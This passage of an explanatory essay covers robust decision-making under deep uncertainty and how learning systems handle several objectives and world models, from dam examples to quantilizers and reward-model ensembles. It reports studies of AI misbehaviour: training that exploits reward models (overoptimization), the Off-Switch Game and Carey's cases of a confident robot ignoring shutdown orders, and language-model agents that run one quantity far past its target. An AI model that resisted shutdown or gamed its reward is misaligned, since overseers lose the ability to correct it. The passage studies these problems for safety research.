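Like weights, the requirements contain value judgements. In the lake study, the expected-utility strategy had a robustness of zero under the baseline because of a difference of about one percentage point in reliability. Singh and colleagues used a single-number rule even to choose the compromise strategy. They scaled the objectives to make them comparable and picked the strategy whose worst score was highest. They call this rule ad hoc and note that people might not accept equal sacrifices on every objective.

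Defenders can reply that the council doesn't have to decide by the number alone. Lempert and three co-authors wrote in 2006 that RDM reduces a complicated problem to a few trade-offs for people to consider, and doesn't determine the best strategy. The BSPS piece raises the related question of whether methods like RDM are new standards for what makes a decision right. If RDM is only a procedure for informing a decision, the council can consider robustness alongside everything else and change the minimum when it sees what the minimum excludes.

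This reply works for a council that examines the results, but not for software that automatically picks the policy with the highest robustness, because that software maximises one number even though it considers many futures. Robust optimisation as Bartholomew and Kwakkel used it is an intermediate case, since it reduces many futures to one number for each of the four objectives but keeps those numbers separate.

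### Do the futures contain hidden probabilities?

*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) examines robust satisficing, the rule of choosing a policy that does acceptably well across a wide range of futures. One of the paper's two challenges is that the rule may seem plausible only because people are implicitly thinking in probabilities. If so, the rule would depend on the probabilities that deep uncertainty is supposed to rule out.

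The dam example shows how analysts can introduce probabilities without noticing. Suppose the town wants an average score of at least 70 and knows only that wet years come, on average, between once in two years and once in ten. If *w* is the probability of a wet year, "keep full" averages 90 − 70*w*, so it is acceptable when wet years come no more often than once in 3.5 years. An analyst who spaces the futures evenly by probability, from 0.1 to 0.5, finds the policy acceptable in 46 per cent of them. An analyst who spaces them evenly by the average interval between wet years, from 2 to 10 years, finds it acceptable in 81 per cent. Neither analyst has stated how likely any future is, but their choice of spacing determines how much weight each possibility gets.

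The lake study's 30,000 failures out of 90,000 also depend on such a choice. The share is one third because three of the nine distributions had the highest average inflow, 0.04. If Singh and colleagues had included three more with that average, the share would almost certainly have been higher, although nothing about the lake would have changed.

Some comparisons don't depend on how the analyst weights the futures. With a minimum of 40, "keep half full" is acceptable in every future where either of the others is, and in one more. In the lake study, the compromise let the lake tip in two futures, both among the 30,000 where the expected-utility strategy also let it tip. The compromise is therefore at least as good at preventing collapse, whatever the probabilities of the futures. But the town also has to decide whether this protection is worth the lost utility, and that depends on how likely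 a high inflow is.

Mogensen and Thorstad also consider reasons for robust satisficing from decision theory and voting theory. We can develop the comparison with voting by treating each future as a voter who approves of every policy that is acceptable in that future. The policy with the most approvals wins. Equal votes need not mean equal probabilities, just as equal votes in an election don't mean that every voter is equally likely to be right. This makes sense if each future is an actual person's forecast, such as that of one of the two hydrologists. It is less convincing for 90,000 computer-generated futures, because an analyst can add voters by sampling some conditions more densely.

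Scenario discovery is a more practical answer because it identifies the conditions under which a policy fails before anyone has to say how likely those conditions are. The parties may still need to judge that likelihood to make the final choice, but they can do so openly and for one question at a time, without first agreeing on a full probability distribution.

### Why settle for good enough?

The other challenge Mogensen and Thorstad discuss is to satisficing itself, which means accepting any result that is good enough. Someone worried about uncertainty could instead maximise something that reflects robustness, as maximin and minimax regret do.

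In *What Makes A Good Decision?*, Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011) defend robust satisficing as a standard of rational choice. They argue that trying to maximise utility may be self-deceptive when uncertainty is severe, and that a person should instead ask what would be good enough and choose the option that achieves it in the widest set of circumstances. This rule still maximises the range of circumstances in which the result is acceptable, but it ignores how far a result lies above or below the acceptable minimum.

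Judging robustness only by whether a policy meets a minimum score can lead to odd choices. Suppose a fourth dam policy scores 95 in a dry year and 45 in a wet one. With a minimum of 40, it is as robust as "keep half full", even though it scores 45 points higher in a dry year and only 5 lower in a wet one. A policy that scored 41 in both years would also be as robust, although "keep half full" dominates it.

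An analyst can handle the last case by removing dominated policies before applying the minimum, as the many-objective search does under its baseline. Choosing between a policy with 50 and 50 and one with 95 and 45 requires something more, such as a higher minimum or a direct comparison by the council. Turan and colleagues didn't use a minimum during their robust search. They maximised the number of submarines at the 10th percentile of the futures and minimised the cost at the 90th, so improvements beyond "enough" still counted. Their results suggest that an analyst can search for robustness without satisficing, at least until people have to choose from the final list.

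Minimums can still help a group agree. The farmer and the shopkeeper can each say what they need without working out how much of one's gain would make up for the other's loss. The comparison with voting fits well here because each person only has to say which policies are acceptable.

A minimum is also easier to defend when it marks a real change in the world. Below the lake's tipping point, a little more phosphorus does a little more harm, but above it the lake can't recover on its own. A score of 40 for the dam marks no such change, so a council that adopts it as a minimum needs another reason to treat 39 and 41 so differently.

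## Can learning systems keep several objectives and several models of the world?

RDM leaves the final choice to people, but a learning system has to turn the objectives and models it keeps into thousands of adjustments or actions, usually with no one monitoring it. In 2019, Parson and colleagues wrote that nobody had used RDM in AI or machine learning. They conjectured that it could make automated decisions more inclusive and equitable, because it looks for policies that perform well under different goals as well as different forecasts. They called this "hopeful speculation" and asked for research on it.

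Researchers had already built learning systems with several rewards or several models of the world before the conjecture was made, so its technical part was less new than it sounds. They have since extended some of these methods to language models. The social part is still speculation. In the experiments below, researchers never asked the people affected by a system whether its decisions had become fairer, and most of the methods omit the stage at which people study a policy's failures and revise their goals.

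### Learning with a list of rewards

Multi-objective reinforcement learning replaces the single reward with a list, or vector, that has one number per objective. A controller that keeps the reservoir full for a year might receive (90, 20) for supply and safety. The value of a policy is then also a list,

**V** = E[**r**<sub>1</sub> + *γ***r**<sub>2</sub> + *γ*²**r**<sub>3</sub> + …],

where **r**<sub>*t*</sub> is the list of rewards at step *t* and *γ* discounts later rewards as before. Since neither of two lists may dominate the other, training often produces a set of policies instead of a single best one.

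A believer in the reward hypothesis would have designers convert the list to one reward before training. In *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014) explain that this conversion takes two steps. Somebody must choose a formula that turns the list of values into one number, and then define a single reward whose total over time equals that number. They describe three situations in which one of these steps is impossible, infeasible or undesirable.

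The weights may be unknown during training. Roijers and colleagues imagine a public transport system that must reduce travel times and pollution. Both have a price, but the price of pollution credits keeps changing, and computing a new plan every day may take too long. The planners can instead compute in advance a set of policies that contains the best one for every possible price, and look up the right one each morning.

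Sometimes nobody can state the weights, for example because a new train line might spoil a beautiful view or because committee members might want different things. An economist could estimate the value of the view from house prices, but Roijers and colleagues argue that people find it much harder to weigh hypothetical trade-offs than to choose between actual alternatives. The system therefore computes the alternatives, and the committee picks one.

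Even with a known formula, the conversion can make learning harder. Suppose the council adds up supply and safety over two years and multiplies the two totals. Keeping the reservoir full for one year and low for the other gives totals of 110 and 110, and a product of 12,100. Keeping it half full in both years gives 10,000, and keeping it full in both gives 7,200. So the best choice in the second year depends on what the controller did in the first. With an ordinary reward that adds up over an unlimited future, there is always a best policy that depends only on the current situation, and standard algorithms rely on this. The learner can again take its past rewards as an input, but there may then be too many situations to handle.

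Roijers and colleagues assume that somebody always reduces the list of values for the different objectives to one number before the system acts, even if only in their head. Philosophers who think some goals have no common measure would reject this assumption, but they could still use the set of policies.

### What more objectives cost

Training a separate network for every policy in the set takes a lot of computing. A common alternative is to train one network that takes the objectives' weights as an extra input. During training, the computer draws random weights for each run through the task, and the network learns which actions suit which weights. An operator can then change the weight on supply from 0.7 today to 0.4 tomorrow without retraining the network.

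Such networks are usually trained to find only policies that score highest under some weighted sum of the objectives. Even a perfectly trained one would therefore never offer "keep half full", whatever weights the operator entered. Park and Sung (2025), in *Reward Dimension Reduction for Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, also point out that researchers have studied how to train the networks far more than how to find out which weights users want.

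Most tests use two to four objectives, and the number of possible weightings grows quickly as more are added. If each weight can change in steps of a tenth, two objectives allow 11 weightings, four allow 286 and sixteen allow about 3.3 million. Park and Sung tried to avoid this growth in a simulated traffic-light problem with sixteen objectives, one for the waiting time in each incoming lane. They compressed the sixteen rewards into four, each a weighted average of all sixteen. They also trained a second network to reconstruct the original rewards from the four, since a more accurate reconstruction meant that the compression had lost less information.

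Every weight in these averages had to be positive, so any policy that was better than the controller's for one lane and no worse for the rest would score higher on all four averages. A fully trained controller would already be using it. The best policies for the four averages are therefore Pareto-optimal for the sixteen lanes. When Park and Sung dropped the requirement for positive weights, the hypervolume (the volume between the solutions found and a fixed bad point) fell to zero.

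With the compression, the hypervolume was 37.9 times that of the same algorithm trained on all sixteen rewards. In a moon-landing game with five objectives compressed to three, it was 8.3 times as large. These ratios exaggerate the underlying gains because hypervolume multiplies across objectives. An improvement of just over 25 per cent on each of sixteen objectives would multiply the hypervolume by 38, and an improvement of about 53 per cent on each of five would multiply it by 8.3.

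The compression also limits what people can ask for. A resident who cares about only one lane can't enter that preference, because all four averages include every lane. The training procedure selects the available trade-offs by how well they summarise the rewards, regardless of whether anybody wants them.

### Language models with several goals

Developers usually combine a language model's rewards before training, so a user who wants a different balance needs a different model. In 2023, Alexandre Ramé and colleagues proposed rewarded soups, a method that offers a choice of balances with less training. They trained one copy of a model on each reward, then averaged the copies' parameters in whatever proportions the user wanted, so two trained copies can provide a range of compromises. In 2025, Raghav Gupta and colleagues trained a single model that takes the desired reward weights in its prompt,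 and reported that it did better than earlier methods on two common benchmarks. Both methods let the user change the weights after training, but someone still has to supply them.

GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, took a different approach for cases where the model can't know what the user wants. Suppose half of all users want a short proof and half want a long one, and the model writes a short proof with probability *p*. A single answer satisfies the user half the time whatever *p* is, so ordinary training has no reason to keep both styles. GX-Chen and colleagues instead draw several answers, count only the best one under each reward function, and average the results. With two answers, the chance that at least one suits the user is

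1 − ½[*p*² + (1 − *p*)²].

This is 0.75 when *p* is one half and only 0.5 when the model always writes in the same style, so training now favours variety. If 70 per cent of users wanted short proofs, the best policy with two answers would write short ones 70 per cent of the time, whereas ordinary training would favour writing them every time.

A test of the method used mathematical problems and four reward functions, each of which gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer within its own range of lengths. Ordinary training produced answers mostly between 400 and 1,600 characters long, while the new method covered all four ranges and solved as many problems overall.

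Counting only the best of several answers makes sense if someone can see them all and choose. A user who sees only one answer gets a random style, and a town can't try several dam policies in the same year. The method is therefore better suited to producing options for people to compare than to acting for them.

### Uncertainty about the goal

A designer who doesn't know the right reward might give the system several candidates and a probability for each. This alone changes little. If candidate *i* has probability *P*<sub>*i*</sub> and gives reward *R*<sub>*i*</sub>, then

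Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *P*<sub>*i*</sub>E[*R*<sub>*i*</sub>] = E[Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *P*<sub>*i*</sub>*R*<sub>*i*</sub>],

so a system that maximises the average over candidates acts exactly as if it had one reward, their mean. GX-Chen and colleagues show an extreme case with a small network that writes whole numbers. One reward function favoured even numbers wherever the other favoured odd ones, and the two were exact opposites. Their average was zero for every answer, so ordinary training taught the network nothing. The new method taught it to produce both kinds.

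The uncertainty starts to matter when the system can learn more before it acts. Suppose a dam controller assigns a probability of 0.7 that an emergency release of water is worth 10 to the town and 0.3 that it is worth −15. Releasing the water has an expected value of 7 − 4.5 = 2.5, and doing nothing is worth 0. If an engineer who knows the town's priorities can approve or block the release, proposing it is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7, because the engineer blocks it whenever it would do harm. A controller that aims only to maximise expected value will therefore propose the release to the engineer first.

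Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell analysed this situation in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), in which a robot decides whether to let a person switch it off. The robot's incentive to defer depends on its uncertainty and on the person's judgement. If the engineer decides wrongly with probability *e*, asking is worth 7 − 11.5*e*, which beats acting alone when *e* is below about 0.39. But if the controller becomes 99 per cent sure that the release is good, asking beats acting only if the engineer is wrong less than about 1.5 per cent of the time.

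As a system learns more about its goal and becomes more certain of it, it asks people for guidance less often. This is fine if it has learned the right goal, but if the true goal was never among its candidates, it may become confident in a wrong one and stop asking. Ryan Carey made this objection in 2018, with examples in which errors in a robot's model lead it to ignore an order to shut down. A designer who wants people to keep control in such cases needs a rule that requires human approval however sure the system is.

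### Groups of reward models

A system that can't ask for guidance can use a cautious rule. Training a language model against a single reward model often raises the reward model's score long after the answers have stopped improving, because the training finds answers that the reward model scores too highly. This is the optimiser's curse with a very large number of options. Using several reward models can help if they make different mistakes.

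In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Thomas Coste, Usman Anwar, Robert Kirk and David Krueger tested whether using several reward models limits overoptimization, in which answers get worse as a system pursues an imperfect model's scores too far. They used a large reward model in place of human judgement and trained groups of smaller models on its judgements. They combined the smaller models' scores cautiously, either by taking the lowest score for each answer or by taking the average and subtracting a penalty for disagreement. When the system picked the best of many answers, these rules practically eliminated the decline in quality and improved the result by up to 70 per cent. They also reduced the decline in reinforcement learning. Real human judgement is less consistent than a large reward model, so these gains may not carry over fully.

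Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) that groups of reward models reduce the problem but don't remove it. Disagreement was more useful among reward models that started from separately trained language models than among those that differed only in their final training, but even the former shared some errors. If every model in the group scores longer answers higher regardless of content, taking the lowest score still favours longer answers.

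GX-Chen and colleagues compared their method with both kinds of cautious rule. Each mathematical problem had eight judges. Six, three or one of them had the correct answer, and the model didn't know which ones. Their method held up better than ordinary training and the cautious rules at these noise levels. It also did better on unseen competition problems, measured by whether at least one of several attempts was right.

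The test was hard for the cautious rules, though. If one judge expects a different answer from the others, no answer satisfies all eight, so the lowest score is always zero and gives the model no training signal. Subtracting the standard deviation from the average also fails when most judges are wrong. If only three judges are correct, the right answer has an average of 0.375 and a standard deviation of 0.484, so it scores −0.109, while an answer that every judge rejects scores 0. Cautious rules work when the judges roughly agree on good answers and differ on bad ones, but they work poorly when the judges disagree about which answers are good, as they would if each represented a different group of residents.

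### Learning for several possible worlds

Engineers often train robots in simulations whose physical properties vary at random. In 2018, OpenAI trained a robotic hand to turn a block in simulations with varying friction, weights and sizes, and the learned policy then worked on a real hand. This training prepares a system for many worlds, but it maximises the average reward over them. It uses one distribution of worlds, as the dam controller does when it simulates ten thousand random years.

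Robust reinforcement learning, which Garud Iyengar, Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui developed around 2005, uses a set of distributions instead. For each situation *s* and action *a*, the designer specifies a set *C*(*s*, *a*) of possible distributions over what happens next. The value of a situation is then

*V*(*s*) = max<sub>*a*</sub> min<sub>*P* in *C*(*s*, *a*)</sub> Σ<sub>*s*′</sub> *P*(*s*′)[*r*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + *γV*(*s*′)].

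This applies Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule at every step. Because the worst case is chosen separately for each situation and action, the computer can solve the problem one step at a time, but the result can be too cautious.

Suppose one hydrologist gives a dry year a probability of 0.4, the other gives it 0.6, and the same one is right every year. A controller that alternates between "keep full" and "keep low" then averages 48 under one policy and 62 under the other, or 55 overall, whichever hydrologist is right. The step-by-step rule assumes the less favourable forecast each time, so it keeps the reservoir half full and scores 50, as before. It loses five points a year by guarding against the possibility that the correct hydrologist changes from year to year.

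Distributionally robust training applies the same idea to a fixed set of examples. Shiori Sagawa, Pang Wei Koh, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Percy Liang (2019) used photographs in which most waterbirds appeared in front of water and most landbirds in front of land. A network that minimises its average error can rely on the background and fail on the few waterbirds photographed on land. Their method divides the examples into groups and minimises the error on the group where it is highest.

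At first this helped little, because a large network can fit every training example in every group, so the worst group's training error falls to zero along with the average error. With stronger protection against overfitting, the method raised accuracy in the worst group by 10 to 40 percentage points on three tasks while keeping average accuracy high. The designers had to define the groups beforehand, so the method can't protect a group they left out.

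In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025), Alexander Appel and Vanessa Kosoy studied learners that start without knowing which set of distributions is correct. The usual guarantees for learning systems require one of the system's models to describe the world exactly. In Appel and Kosoy's framework, a model can leave part of the world unspecified. For example, it might only restrict the chance of a dry year to between 0.4 and 0.6, and let the chance vary within that range in any way, even in response to the controller's past choices.

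Appel and Kosoy compare the learner's average reward with the best average that someone who knew the correct set could guarantee. The learner's total shortfall is its regret, and a regret bound limits how fast regret can grow. If it grows like the square root of the number of decisions, for example, the average shortfall after 10,000 decisions is a tenth of what it was after 100. Appel and Kosoy worked out which problems allow a bound under which regret grows more slowly than the number of decisions. They don't address how much computing the learner would need, so their results show that such learning is possible in principle but don't provide a practical algorithm. A learner that meets this standard may also be as cautious as the worst-case rule behind it.

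Other recent methods examine many futures but still rely on a single distribution to weigh them. *Admissibility Alignment* (Duffey, 2026) proposes testing an AI system's policies in many simulated worlds with different value weights. A policy is admissible if it rarely breaks a rule and its worst results aren't too bad on average. The system then compares admissible policies by expected utility. The minimum requirements resemble those of RDM, but the worlds and weights come from assumed probability distributions, so people who disagree about the forecast would have to settle that before they could trust the test.

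The method in *Expected Hypervolume Maximization for Multiobjective Optimization Under Uncertainties* (Trappler, 2026) keeps several objectives and searches for a set of options, but it does so by maximising one number, the set's average hypervolume over a known distribution. Both proposals therefore fit much of Parson and colleagues' description of automated systems, although their users would see more than one result.

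### Limiting how hard a system pursues a score

A system can also keep a doubtful objective but pursue it less hard. Satisficing is the simplest version, but it gives little protection by itself. Suppose a flaw in the dam simulator gives one dangerous policy a score of 1,000. A controller that accepts any score of at least 50 may still choose that policy, since the rule doesn't favour ordinary options over extreme ones.

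Jessica Taylor proposed a rule with a firmer guarantee in *Quantilizers* (2016). The designer starts with a base distribution over actions that is fairly safe, such as the policies that experienced engineers would propose. The system ranks the actions by score and picks at random from the top fraction *q*, keeping their relative probabilities from the base distribution. If the engineers would propose 1,000 policies with equal probability and *q* is 0.1, the system picks one of the best 100 at random. It has a 1 per cent chance of choosing the flawed policy, which a maximiser would be certain to choose.

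A quantiliser is at most 1/*q* times as likely as the base distribution to take any particular action, so its expected harm is at most 1/*q* times as high. This holds for every kind of harm that depends on the action taken, including kinds the designer never considered. The loss in performance may be small. If the policies' scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, picking from the top tenth averages 95, compared with 50 for the engineers and 100 for a maximiser.

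The guarantee weakens as the system makes more decisions. If each decision carries a 1 per cent risk of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in 100 independent decisions is about 63 per cent, compared with about 10 per cent for the engineers. The designer also needs a base distribution that is safe and good enough, which is hard to find for tasks people have never done. A quantiliser still has only one objective, so it can limit the damage from a bad trade-off between supply and safety but can't show what other trade-offs are possible.

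Language-model developers already use something similar when they draw *n* answers from a model and keep the one with the highest reward. This makes any given answer at most *n* times as likely as when the model writes only one. Drawing 16 answers therefore limits optimization against the reward model in a way that long training does not.

### Do language-model agents keep goals in balance?

Language models can also receive several goals as plain instructions, with no formula to combine them. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested whether two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, could balance such goals over 100 steps. They ran four tasks ten times per model. At each step, the model received the full history and a separate reward for each objective, but no total, and replied with one or two numbers.

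| Task | What the model had to do | What usually went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sustainable harvest | Take a steady amount from a crop that regrows | GPT-4o mini took too little, Claude 3.5 Haiku too much |
| One level | Keep one quantity near a target | Little |
| Two levels | Keep two independent quantities near their targets | One quantity rose far above its target |
| Two growing totals | Divide ten units per step between two goals with shrinking rewards | All ten units went to one goal |

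The failures often came after a good start. In one run with two levels, GPT-4o mini kept both quantities near 100 for about 40 steps, then raised the second to more than 300. In another, it added 15 units, then 20, then 25, and by step 99 it was adding 325 at a time and the second quantity was nearly 11,000 above its target. The model earned one point for each unit it added and lost ten for each unit of excess, so in that step it gained 325 points and lost about 110,000.

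In a run of the last task, Claude 3.5 Haiku first divided its units fairly evenly but gave all ten to the first goal from step 11 onwards. The totals ended at 1,076 and 154. This earned about 254 points from harvesting, compared with about 337 for an even division. The penalty for imbalance also reached 460 points in the final step alone. Adding a sentence to the instructions about the benefit of balance improved the results but didn't prevent all the failures.

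Pihlakas and Kuriakose compare this behaviour to that of a runaway optimiser, a system that pursues one quantity without limit. The comparison fits the pattern well, but a system that was really maximising its reward would not have given up so much of it. They suggest that the models may have copied their own earlier replies, which fits the steady sequence of 15, 20 and 25. They also suggest that training on weighted sums teaches models to favour extremes, but they didn't test the explanations against each other. A natural first test would be to run the same tasks without the history, since the models didn't need it to choose well.

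The study also doesn't establish how common the failures are, because Pihlakas and Kuriakose found them by reading the records and published examples of each type but no overall failure rates. Both models date from 2024 and are far weaker than current ones.

Later work gives some reason to expect better from newer models, though it tested a different task. *Inherited Goal Drift*, a 2026 paper, studied language-model agents that managed a simulated hedge fund with instructions to maximise profit. Recent models mostly kept to that goal even when the researchers pressured them to abandon it. But when they took over a record in which a weaker agent had already drifted from the goal, they often drifted too. Keeping to one goal is easier than balancing two, so this result doesn't show that the same models would have passed the tests with two levels.

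*Beyond the greenwash* (2026) deals more directly with the pressure to drop all goals but one. It examines a preference for outcomes that are good for people, the living world and the AI system's own capabilities, and considers pressures such as quotas, threats to decommission the system and orders to treat one metric as the only objective. An employer could put any of these in an ordinary instruction to an agent at work.

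For tasks as simple as those in *BioBlue*, a designer could use a short program instead of a language model to keep quantities in balance. The program would add whatever is missing when a quantity is below its target and otherwise wait, which would avoid the runaway growth. The language model could still help people choose the targets.
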